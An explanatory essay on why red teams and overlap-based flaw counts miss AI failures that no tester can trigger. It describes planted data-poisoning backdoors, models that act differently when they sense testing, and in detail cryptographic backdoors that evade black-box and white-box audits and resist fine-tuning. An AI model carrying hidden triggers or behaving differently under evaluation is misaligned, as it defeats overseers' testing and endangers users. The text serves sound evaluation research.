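# AI failures that no red team can trigger

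## Red teams, overlap counts and what a zero chance of detection means

Red teaming means searching for ways to make an AI system fail, so that its developer can fix the failures or decide against a release. People or automated systems send the model awkward inputs, put it in odd situations and record what goes wrong. Some failures never turn up, because no red team has any real chance of triggering them. A developer would still like to know how many of these failures a model has.

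Suppose someone tampers with the training data of a company's customer-service assistant, so that its reply includes other customers' records whenever a message contains a secret phrase. Months later, the company hires two red teams to test the assistant separately for a week. One team reports 40 flaws and the other 36, with 30 on both lists. Since the second team found 30 of the first team's 40, the company reasons that it probably finds about three-quarters of all flaws, which would put the total at about 48. The two lists together contain 46 flaws, so the company concludes that only about two remain. Neither team typed the secret phrase or had any reason to.

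The company reasoned about flaws the way ecologists reason about fish. Ecologists net some fish, mark them, put them back, then net again and count how many of the second catch carry marks. The smaller the marked share, the larger the population it suggests. This method is called capture–recapture, and the same reasoning applies when two friends proofread an essay. If they circle the same typos, the essay seems nearly clean, but if each circles typos the other missed, there are probably plenty more. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to structured work with AI systems, applies the method to defects found by two reviewers and concludes that two or three passes catch nearly all of them. Its worked example offers little evidence for this, since one reviewer found nothing and the other found twelve defects, and the guide acknowledges that the confidence interval is extremely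 wide.

The inference needs every fish to have had some chance of swimming into the net. The secret phrase breaks that condition.

### What a red team does, and with what access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a red team as evaluators who search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, they can adapt to the system they are testing. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* sets out the basic procedure for models that might deliberately work against their developer's safety measures. After training and before release, the team searches hard for inputs on which the model does something very bad, looks at the worst cases and advises on whether to deploy. People can write the inputs, another language model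 can generate them, or an algorithm can compute them from the model's internals.

In practice the exercises have little in common. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some engagements lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some instructions asked people only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. For example, a team told to look for bad medical advice will find a data leak only by accident. They also conclude that two exercises aimed at the same harm in the same system may have almost nothing in common in their instructions.

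Red teams usually aim for "coverage" of the whole "harm surface", according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which adds that red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Without one, it is hard to say what it means when a red team finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating this as a sign of low risk, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

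Black-box access lets a searcher only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the values that the network computes on the way to an answer). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put a grey-box level between the two. It includes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative and separately lists "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and the developer's internal results. The borders between levels are not settled, since Charnock and colleagues count a view of the model's written-out reasoning as black-box and *Frontier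 AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box.

A black-box team can only try inputs, and it can test only a small fraction of what a person could type. A white-box team can work out which internal values push the model towards a bad output and compute an input from them, or change the values directly, and so find behaviour that querying alone would miss. Outside teams often have only black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

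### Detection probability

A flaw is a distinct way the system can fail, and it counts once no matter how many inputs expose it. For example, five hundred phrasings that all get the system to reveal a customer's address count as one flaw. A searcher is any team, tool or auditor, together with its access, budget and time. The detection probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that searcher *j* finds flaw *i* before its budget runs out.

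The detection probability has two subscripts because it depends on both the team and the flaw. If an assistant leaks order histories only to customers who write in Portuguese, a team of English speakers with one afternoon has next to no chance of noticing. With a Portuguese speaker, the team may find the leak within an hour, although the model hasn't changed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about rates of harmful output, which evaluators tend to report as though they were properties of the model alone. These rates also depend on how hard the evaluators try to elicit the behaviour, the threat they have in mind, how they sample and how they score the answers. Scoring matters because a team can trigger a flaw and still miss it if its judge passes the output as harmless.

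Luck also affects what a search finds. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models rediscover known software vulnerabilities, different models found different bugs, and so did repeated passes by the same model.

For the simplest kind of searcher the probability has an exact expression. Let the searcher make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *q* of setting off the flaw, and let it always recognise the flaw when it appears. The searcher misses only if every attempt misses, so

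p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a chance *q* above zero of triggering the failure, the chance *p* of triggering it at least once in *n* attempts approaches 1 as *n* grows, though perhaps slowly. If *q* is zero, *p* is zero for every *n*. Real red teams choose each attempt based on earlier answers, so *q* does not stay fixed for them. But if none of the inputs available to a team contains the trigger, the team cannot trigger the failure, whatever order it tries them in.

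A flaw is unreachable if every searcher in the exercise has a zero chance of detecting it, or a chance too small to matter. If one team would miss a flaw but another would find it easily, the remedy is to hire the other team. But a second team with the same black-box access, brief and week to work in probably has many of the first team's blind spots. The two teams' findings may then agree closely even though neither team could have found the remaining flaws.

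### Triggers, and the difference between testing and use

The assistant's hidden rule is a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor as a rule that an attacker implants in a model, which makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves its behaviour on clean input unchanged. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the model gives the same answers as one without a backdoor until the trigger appears. The trigger can be a phrase, a set of short strings scattered over a conversation, or an event, such as someone fine-tuning the model. Even without an attacker, training can leave a model with a fault that shows only in certain circumstances, and the word "trigger" covers those circumstances too.

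How often a trigger comes up depends on where the inputs come from. The test distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in testing, and the deployment distribution is the mix it receives in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but which is used in a region where nearly every trip is snowy. In another of Srivastava's examples, developers test a language model on prompts that are rarely abusive and then release it to the public, where some users send almost nothing but abusive prompts.

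*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, explains why ordinary pre-release tests differ from real traffic. The tests may not cover the full range of uses, and they rely heavily on prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

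A red team's job is to look for trouble, so how often a flaw appears in ordinary use is a poor guide to the team's chance of detecting it. In an afternoon, a team may find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that ordinary users would hardly ever type. The same team may miss a fault that routine spreadsheets trigger a thousand times a day.

### Four ways for the chance to be zero, or nearly zero

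"No red team can trigger it" can describe four quite different situations.

Some failures occur only under conditions that a red team cannot construct. Redwood Research imagines a model that misbehaves only when its context is full of research papers, tool details and experimental results of the kind an AI company will have two months after the release. If every input the team can build falls short of that condition, the probability of detection is exactly zero. A good enough fake might meet the condition, especially if the condition is less exacting. Redwood Research considers such fakes possible, but very laborious to make and hard to clear of telltale signs. If a fake has some chance of passing, the probability of detection is small but not zero.

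Sometimes the team could construct the trigger but has no feasible way to find out what to construct. A safe with a thirty-digit code is an example. Anyone can enter thirty digits, but a machine that tried a billion codes a second would need about thirty trillion years to try them all. The chance of opening the safe is not exactly zero, since the first guess might be right. Cryptographers call a probability negligible when it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the key. The chance of guessing the code is negligible in this sense, because each extra digit makes the search ten times as long, though it adds almost no work for the owner. The assistant's secret phrase is similarly hard to find if it is long and random, but a patient team may well find it if it is a common expression. Cryptographic methods can produce hard-to-find triggers by design, assuming that certain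 computations are infeasible, which experts believe but nobody has proved.

Other failures are rare, but any searcher could trigger them. If a light switch sparks once in ten million presses, an inspector who presses it a thousand times has about one chance in ten thousand of seeing a spark. That chance is small but not zero, and ten times as many presses make it nearly ten times larger. With the safe, ten times as many tries only make up for one extra digit in the code. Nobody can make the switch spark on demand, whereas the person who planted the secret phrase can set off the leak whenever they like. A failure that is rare in testing can still happen often in use. If a million homes had the switch and people in each home pressed it ten times a day, there would be about one spark a day on average.

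The flaw may also not exist yet when the test takes place. A mechanic who inspects a car in March cannot find a nail that it picks up in May. After testing an AI system, developers may train the model further, connect it to new tools or alter its scaffolding, the software that assembles a model's prompts and carries out its actions. Charnock and colleagues observe that scaffolding can change performance a good deal while the underlying model stays the same. They also see a drawback in long evaluations before release, since the version tested may differ too much from the version released. A search that ended before the flaw began had exactly zero chance of finding it. That zero is due to the search's timing, not to how hard the flaw is to find, and a later search might find it at once.

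A red team's access can determine whether its chance of detecting a failure is zero. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by fine-tuning. A black-box team cannot fine-tune the model, so it has zero chance of finding the backdoor. A grey-box team can fine-tune the model and watch the result, and may find the backdoor if it thinks to look for the right change. A customer who sees only outputs might say that the bad behaviour began with the fine-tuning, although the rule behind it was already in the weights.

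Within a single exercise, it makes no practical difference whether the chance of triggering a flaw is zero or one in a trillion, because the red team will almost certainly miss it either way. The difference matters when a developer is deciding whether to test more. Enough extra attempts will reveal a flaw that occurs intermittently. Extra guesses will not find a secret trigger with too many possible values to search within any realistic budget, and repeating a test cannot reveal a flaw that depends on missing conditions, such as many simultaneous users, until those conditions are present.

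The red teams testing the company's customer-service assistant had effectively no chance of guessing the secret phrase, so it added nothing to the 40 flaws on one list, the 36 on the other or the 30 on both. If the saboteur had planted fifty such phrases, those three numbers would be the same, and the company would still conclude that only a couple of flaws remained.

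## Why overlap between teams cannot count flaws that no team can find

Suppose two new red teams test the assistant, and their lists overlap less than before. The first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 distinct flaws.

Since the second team found half of the first team's list, the company's earlier reasoning puts the total at twice 50, or 100, and 30 flaws remain. With n₁ and n₂ flaws on the two lists and m on both, the estimate is

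N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) set out its assumptions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The population must stay the same throughout, which rules out flaws that appear only after the test. The two searches must be independent, and within each search every member must be equally easy to catch.

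Some flaws in an AI system are easier to catch than others, which usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose some of the assistant's flaws show up only in English and the rest only in Portuguese. Among the English flaws, each team finds 30, with 18 in common, which gives an estimate of 50. Among the Portuguese flaws, the first team finds 10 and the second 20, with 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 100. These are the same lists as before, but sorting them by language raises the estimated total from 100 to 150. The first team caught mostly the easier English flaws, so the second team's success in finding the same ones made it look better at finding flaws in general than it was.

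### Adding flaws that nobody can reach

Suppose the original estimate was right and the assistant has 100 flaws. If a saboteur adds 30 backdoors with long random triggers, the true total is 130. With 3,000 backdoors, it is 3,100. As with the secret phrase, the teams' lists stay the same, so the estimate is 100 in both cases.

No cleverer formula can recover the missing number from these lists. Statisticians compare possible totals by their likelihood, which is the probability of getting the observed data if a given total were correct. Let R be the number of reachable flaws, and let a and b be the chances that the first and second teams find any one of them. A reachable flaw ends up on both lists with probability ab, on the first list only with probability a(1 − b), on the second only with probability (1 − a)b, and on neither with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The teams found 20 flaws in common,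 20 that only the first team found and 30 that only the second team found. The likelihood is therefore

L = R! / [20! 20! 30! (R − 70)!] × (ab)²⁰ × [a(1 − b)]²⁰ × [(1 − a)b]³⁰ × [(1 − a)(1 − b)]ᴿ⁻⁷⁰.

An unreachable flaw is certain to appear on neither list, so it multiplies the likelihood by 1. Any number U of such flaws also multiplies it by 1, so the lists are exactly as probable with no unreachable backdoors as with 3,000. U is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine it.

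The result is almost the same when the chance of finding a flaw is tiny but not zero. Suppose that instead of backdoors the assistant has 100 extra flaws, and each team has one chance in a thousand of finding any one of them. Together the two teams would find on average 100 × (1 − 0.999²), or about 0.2 of a flaw. About four times out of five they find none, and their lists don't change. If one team finds one of the extra flaws, the estimate rises from 100 to about 102, while the true total is 200.

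### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed a method that allows for flaws that differ in difficulty, but it gives only a lower bound on the number of flaws. Let p be the chance that each of two equally skilled teams finds a given flaw, where p varies from flaw to flaw. Both teams find the flaw with probability p², exactly one finds it with probability 2p(1 − p), and both miss it with probability (1 − p)².

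Now add these probabilities up over all the flaws. The sum of p² should be about 20, the number of flaws on both lists. The sum of p(1 − p) should be about 25, which is half of the 50 flaws that appear on only one list. The sum of (1 − p)² is the expected number of flaws that both teams missed. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, states that

[sum of p(1 − p)]² ≤ [sum of p²] × [sum of (1 − p)²].

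The number missed is therefore at least about 25² / 20, or 31, and the total is at least about 101. The Lincoln–Petersen method gives a slightly lower figure, 100, because it allows one team to be better than the other. The lower bound is exact only when every flaw is equally easy to find. The more the flaws differ in how easy they are to find, the further the true total may be above 101.

An unreachable flaw has p = 0, so it adds nothing to the first two sums and 1 to the third. With 3,000 backdoors in the assistant, Chao's lower bound is still about 101, which is correct because the total number of flaws, 3,100, is higher.

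More teams can raise the lower bound. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) derives a series of increasingly sharp bounds that also use the numbers of items seen three times, four times and so on. The paper applies them to 2,586 short genetic sequences from 1,825 genes, 1,434 of which turned up only once. Chao's formula gives a total of at least 5,889 genes, and a sharper bound in the series raises that to about 7,400. The sharper bounds are also noisier. The series rises toward the true number of genes that had some chance of turning up, but the model leaves out any that had none.

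Mao and Lindsay also prove that a useful upper limit is impossible without further assumptions. For a 95% upper limit on the odds that an item goes unseen to hold regardless of how detection probabilities vary, it must be infinite at least 95% of the time. This is because a large group of items with detection probabilities very close to zero hardly changes the data. Mao and Lindsay quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that in most cases one could estimate only a lower bound on the number of species, since there might always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

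### The same findings from different totals

Flaws with a zero or near-zero chance of detection are the extreme case of a wider problem. *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) concluded that when detection probabilities vary, the data cannot determine the population size unless the analyst imposes conditions. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes, and that even very large samples do not distinguish between these models.

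One of Link's examples translates easily to red teaming. Four equally skilled teams test a system with 256 flaws. Each team has a 1 in 4 chance of finding any of 192 harder flaws and a 3 in 4 chance of finding any of 64 easier ones. On average, 84 flaws will appear on exactly one team's list, 54 on two, 36 on three and 21 on all four. Together, the teams will find an average of 195 distinct flaws and miss 61.

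A second system has 384 flaws. Their detection probabilities follow a smooth curve, and many are close to zero. On average, four teams will again find 84 flaws once, 54 twice, 36 three times and 21 four times. They will again have found 195 distinct flaws, but this time they will have missed 189.

The two systems match because the expected counts depend on the detection probabilities only through the sums of p, p², p³ and p⁴ over all flaws, which are 96, 48, 30 and 21 in both systems. An unreachable flaw has p = 0, so it increases the number of flaws by 1 but adds nothing to these sums. Adding a thousand unreachable flaws to either system would not change what the teams should expect to find.

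Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that the two totals produce slightly different data. The average number of distinct finds is 195 in both systems, but that number would vary more between exercises in the system with 384 flaws. But a single exercise gives only one number of distinct finds, which is very little evidence of how much the number varies. When Farcomeni and Tardella simulated the two cases and picked whichever total had the higher likelihood, they were right 76% of the time when the true total was 256 and only 41% when it was 384. They also show that as the population grows, the estimate settles on a lower bound, which may be well below the true total.

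The loophole also works only if each flaw's reachability is determined separately by chance. If a saboteur has planted a fixed number of unreachable backdoors, the number of distinct finds varies exactly as it would without them.

### What an upper bound needs

To limit the total from above, one has to know that no flaw is too hard to find. Suppose every team has at least a chance p of finding every flaw, and the teams search independently. The chance that five teams all miss a given flaw is then at most (1 − p)⁵. If there are N flaws, the teams should expect to find at least N × [1 − (1 − p)⁵] of them. If they found 70, N can be at most about

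70 / [1 − (1 − p)⁵].

| Smallest chance p that a team finds any given flaw | Chance that at least one of five teams finds it | Largest total that fits 70 finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 72 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 171 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | about 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | about 14,000 |
| 0 | 0% | no limit |

The 70 finds are the same in every row, and only the assumption about the hardest flaw changes. The figures also leave out luck. At p = 0.1, allowing for it with 95% confidence would raise the limit from 171 to about 200. Shared blind spots matter much more. If all five teams use the same methods and miss the same things, five searches may find little more than one would. The five teams together then have only a 0.1 chance of finding the hardest flaw, and the limit rises to 700.

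Even with a minimum detection probability, the data do not determine a single total, although Huggins had suggested that a minimum might be enough. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives a counterexample with six searches, in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. Two different sets of detection probabilities produce exactly the same expected pattern of captures, but for every 100 animals seen, one set implies 22 unseen animals and the other implies 15. The minimum does limit the possible totals. If 100 animals are seen, they should make up at least about 5% of the population, so the population is at most about 2,000.

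The teams' lists cannot establish a minimum probability of detecting a flaw. A company might plant flaws and see how many the teams find, but that measures the chance of finding flaws like the planted ones. A saboteur who chooses a long random trigger is trying to keep the probability of detection below any useful minimum.

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes counting only the members of a population whose chance of being observed exceeds a chosen threshold, and proves that this gives a smaller guaranteed error than counting everyone. A red-team report could likewise estimate the number of flaws that a similar team would have at least a one-in-ten chance of finding. That count would leave out flaws like the secret phrase, and the report's readers would know this.

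### Filling the gap with assumptions

A Bayesian analyst assigns a prior probability to each possible number of unreachable flaws, then multiplies it by the likelihood of the data given that number. Suppose a developer begins 90% sure that there are no backdoors and gives a 10% chance that there are 3,000. The test results are equally likely in both cases, so the developer should still believe 90% and 10% afterward. The test can shift these figures only if the developer already believed that the numbers of ordinary flaws and backdoors were linked, for instance because careless companies have more of both. A long list of ordinary flaws would then be a reason to suspect more backdoors. How strong a reason depends on the assumed link, which the developer cannot check from the overlap between lists.

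Covariates are recorded features of each flaw, such as the language in which it shows up. They can correct a real error, as when sorting the lists by language raised the earlier estimate from 100 to 150. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that estimating a population's size essentially comes down to estimating the chance that a member appears on at least one list. The analyst then divides the number of members observed by that chance. Good covariates let the analyst estimate the chance separately for each kind of flaw. But for backdoors with secret triggers, both the number found and the chance of finding one are zero, and dividing zero by zero gives no estimate of how many exist.

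Another approach is to assume that the detection probabilities follow a particular kind of distribution. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, prove that this works as long as the assumption is right. If the flaws fall into m groups, each with its own detection probability, 2m or more searches are enough to determine the total. Two teams are therefore enough only if every flaw is equally easy to find, while four are enough for two groups. The theorems exclude detection probabilities of zero, because allowing them would make the total impossible to determine.

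In a reply printed with the article by Holzmann and colleagues, Link points out that analysts tend to choose a curve for convenience. The examples with 256 and 384 flaws come from this reply. Four searches are enough to give a definite total to an analyst who assumes two groups of flaws, and also to one who assumes the smooth curve. One total would be 50% higher than the other, but both would fit the data equally well.

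Holzmann and colleagues suggest that analysts who do not want to assume a curve might prefer a method such as the jackknife, which does not require them to specify one. Link replies that the jackknife still makes assumptions, but they are harder to see. When there are many searches, it amounts to drawing a smooth curve through the numbers of animals caught once, twice, three times and so on, and extending it back to zero catches. The same kind of extrapolation from 84, 54, 36 and 21 gives about 135 missed flaws. The true number was 61 in the first system and 189 in the second. Link recommends looking for what causes the differences in detectability and recording those causes as covariates, which helps with every flaw that somebody has a chance of finding.

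### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

The Good–Turing estimate gives a real upper limit without any assumption about how detection probabilities vary, but it is a limit on something else. Suppose an automated red team sends the assistant a million prompts, each drawn independently from the same source, and sorts the results by the type of failure, with "no failure" as one of the types. If 300 types appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next prompt will produce a type not yet seen is 300 in a million, or 0.03%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee for this estimate. With n independent draws, the error is, with 95% probability, no more than

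1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

For a million prompts, this is about half a percentage point, so the chance that the next prompt turns up something new is very probably below 0.6%.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. Fuzzers, like red teams, often choose new inputs based on earlier results, so their attempts are not independent. Böhme ran a popular adaptive fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. This is encouraging for automated red teams, although the attempts of people who change tactics over a week may be less independent than the fuzzer's.

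Böhme's working hypothesis concerns undiscovered behaviours "within the fuzzer's search space". A backdoor whose trigger the red team will almost never generate adds almost nothing to the chance that the team's next prompt finds something new. The 0.6% limit would still be correct if the assistant had 3,000 such backdoors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the risk from an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's, which excludes the person who planted the secret phrase and can trigger the backdoor with one message.

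Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover. In the 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wanted to know how many new species a second trip would bring. He could estimate this well without knowing how many species lived there. A standard method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts the number of new species on a second trip of the same length as the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

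For the systems with 256 and 384 flaws, the Good–Toulmin estimate from the four teams' counts is that four more such teams would find 84 − 54 + 36 − 21, or 45, new flaws. The true averages are about 42 and 47, respectively. Of Eriksson's two questions, the lists are therefore a good guide to how many new flaws four more teams would find, but a poor guide to whether 61 or 189 flaws remain. Predictions also get worse the further ahead they go. Eriksson notes that without further assumptions, one can look ahead only by a multiple of the first search's length, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of that length. Making the first search a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed amount to the multiple.

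### Inspections where researchers knew the defects

Software engineers have tested these methods on documents whose defects they already knew. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where professionals searched for defects in eight requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software must do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. For every possible pair of readers of each document, they estimated the number of defects from the overlap in the pair's findings and compared the estimate with the known number. They did the same with larger groups.

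With two readers, three of the main estimators were typically too low by 36%, 45% and 52%. The 45% error came from the estimator that, like Lincoln–Petersen, allows for differences in skill between readers but assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. An error of that size would give an estimate of 16 for a document with 29 defects. With three readers, the same estimators were typically 28% to 34% too low. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers, and recommended the jackknife for four or more.

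They also tried scaling up new estimates to offset past underestimation, which was 45% for one method. This did not work for individual documents. When the original estimate was far too low, the corrected one usually remained too low, and when the original was nearly right, the corrected one was too high. The correction also made the estimates more erratic, roughly tripling their variance for that method.

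Estimates based on overlap are not always too low. Briand and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on computer code in which a similar estimator consistently overestimated the number of defects, apparently because the inspectors had already found almost all of them. Adding inspectors can also make estimates more accurate. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates produced* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors to work out how many are needed to get within 5% to 20% of the actual number of defects. Its results favoured a different family of estimators over the jackknife. Few companies could assign 73 people to one document, but a large public red-teaming event might have many more participants.

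All of these comparisons, though, depend on how the "actual" number of defects was obtained. In the NASA experiments, the experimenters put known defects back into the documents before giving them to the readers. Half of the documents contained mistakes that their writers had made while drafting them, and the other half contained mistakes discovered in later stages of development. Somebody had therefore already found every defect on the answer key. A defect that nobody noticed would be missing from both the readers' lists and the answer key, so an estimate could match the key perfectly without counting it.

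## Backdoors protected by cryptography

To put an upper limit on the number of flaws, a developer has to know that none is too hard to find. A saboteur can use cryptography to make a flaw as hard to trigger as a digital signature is to forge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

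In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer which few digits of an application to change, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes without learning anything about the backdoor.

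### A lock that anyone can check but only the owner can open

The firm could begin by choosing a secret pattern of 100 odds and evens at random. Suppose the model takes in several hundred numbers. The firm divides them into 100 groups and adds a rule that counts the positive numbers in each group and overrides the model's verdict if the counts match the pattern. Any given application matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The firm can make any application match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

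Goldwasser and colleagues use a rule like this as an introductory example, because it has two weaknesses that digital signatures remove. The pattern is part of the model, so anyone who can read the weights can copy it. Customers who compare enough doctored applications can also work out the pattern, and then they no longer need the firm.

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. To sign a message, the owner uses the signing key to compute a string of digits from it, called the signature. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature matches a message, and a signature copied onto a different message fails the check.

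Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme by imagining a forger who has the verification key and can ask the owner to sign any messages the forger chooses. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature that the owner did not supply. "Efficient" means that the forger's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but online banking and software updates already rely on assumptions of this kind.

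The firm can now treat each application as three parts: the main content w, one digit y that stands for a verdict, and some low-order digits σ. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model h̃ works as follows:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the verdict y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

To help a customer, the firm sets y to "approve", signs the result and writes the signature into the low-order digits. The model contains only the verification key.

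### Why finding the trigger would mean forging a signature

The two models give the same verdict on every application that lacks a valid signature. So a red team that sends applications and reads the verdicts can tell the models apart only if it sends an application with a valid signature.

Suppose an efficient red team had a realistic chance of finding an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. A forger could take any honest model, add the signature check using only the published verification key, and give the result to the team to test. By examining every application the team sends for a valid signature, the forger would have a realistic chance of obtaining a forged one. A secure signature scheme rules that out, so no efficient team has a realistic chance of finding such an input.

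This argument doesn't depend on how the team searches, so it also covers a team that bases each attempt on all the earlier answers. It assumes only that the team has limited computing power and lacks the signing key.

The team may even read the weights. These contain the verification key, but a secure signature scheme prevents forgery even by someone who has that key. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that even with a full description of the backdoored model, no efficient procedure can find an input on which it differs from the original. A white-box team might well notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it. The team could report the check as suspicious, but it could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor.

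The bank's accuracy tests miss the backdoor for the same reason. The last digits of a real customer's application have only a negligible chance of forming a valid signature, so the backdoored model is as accurate on real customers as the model without the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

The definitions compare the models that come out of an honest training procedure with those that come out of the saboteur's. A detector receives a model from one of the two procedures and either flags it as backdoored or passes it. The detector's advantage is

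| Pr[it flags a backdoored model] − Pr[it flags an honest model] |.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient detector that can only query the model has a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from honest ones. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for efficient detectors that have the model's complete description, including its weights. If such a detector flags 5% of honest models, it also flags 5% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount.

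A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even for applications the observer chose, does not help an efficient observer make new ones. The definition requires only that seeing them be no help, because an observer may find some inputs that cause errors anyway. Many models have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause errors even when no one has planted a backdoor.

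The signature backdoor meets this definition. The observer would have to forge a signature to make a new signed application, so any other input they find that fools the model must be an ordinary adversarial example. The signed applications did not help them find it, because they could have generated a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into the model and made their own signed examples. Investigators who find a doctored application in the bank's records could resubmit it and watch the model approve it. They would then know that the model has a backdoor, but they could not trigger it with any other application.

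The theorem for signatures states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The theorem therefore applies to classifiers of any design.

A red team with grey-box access might try to disrupt the backdoor by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's errors, and a check that never succeeds usually has no effect on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a saboteur can make any network immune to this kind of training. The new network runs three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one vote, which isn't enough to change the output, so training leaves the weights as they are. A client might find it odd, though, that training never changes the model.

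### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

An auditor who inspects the network can see the signature check, so white-box undetectability needs another technique. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two training methods. Both use a small network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never updates. The saboteur uses the prescribed method and data, and cheats only when drawing the random numbers.

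One of these methods, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights drawn from a bell curve and b is a random shift. Training decides how much each unit counts, and the sign of the weighted total gives the verdict. The saboteur chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g · k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The total reverses as well, and unless it was almost zero to begin with, so does the verdict.

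The doctored weights look like an ordinary bell curve in nearly every direction, but along the secret direction k they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call them "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone with a detector for backdoored networks could also use it to detect pancakes, by completing the honest training on top of the suspect weights and running the detector on the finished network.

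Earlier work had shown that detecting such layers is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Cryptographers make the same kind of assumption when they design codes to withstand quantum computers.

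This backdoor is replicable. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract the original from the doctored version to get k, then add k to any other application.

The other training method uses ReLU units, which output g · x when that value is positive and zero otherwise. The network compares their average output with a threshold. The saboteur gives the weights slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Pushing an application in that direction raises the average above the threshold, so the backdoor can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

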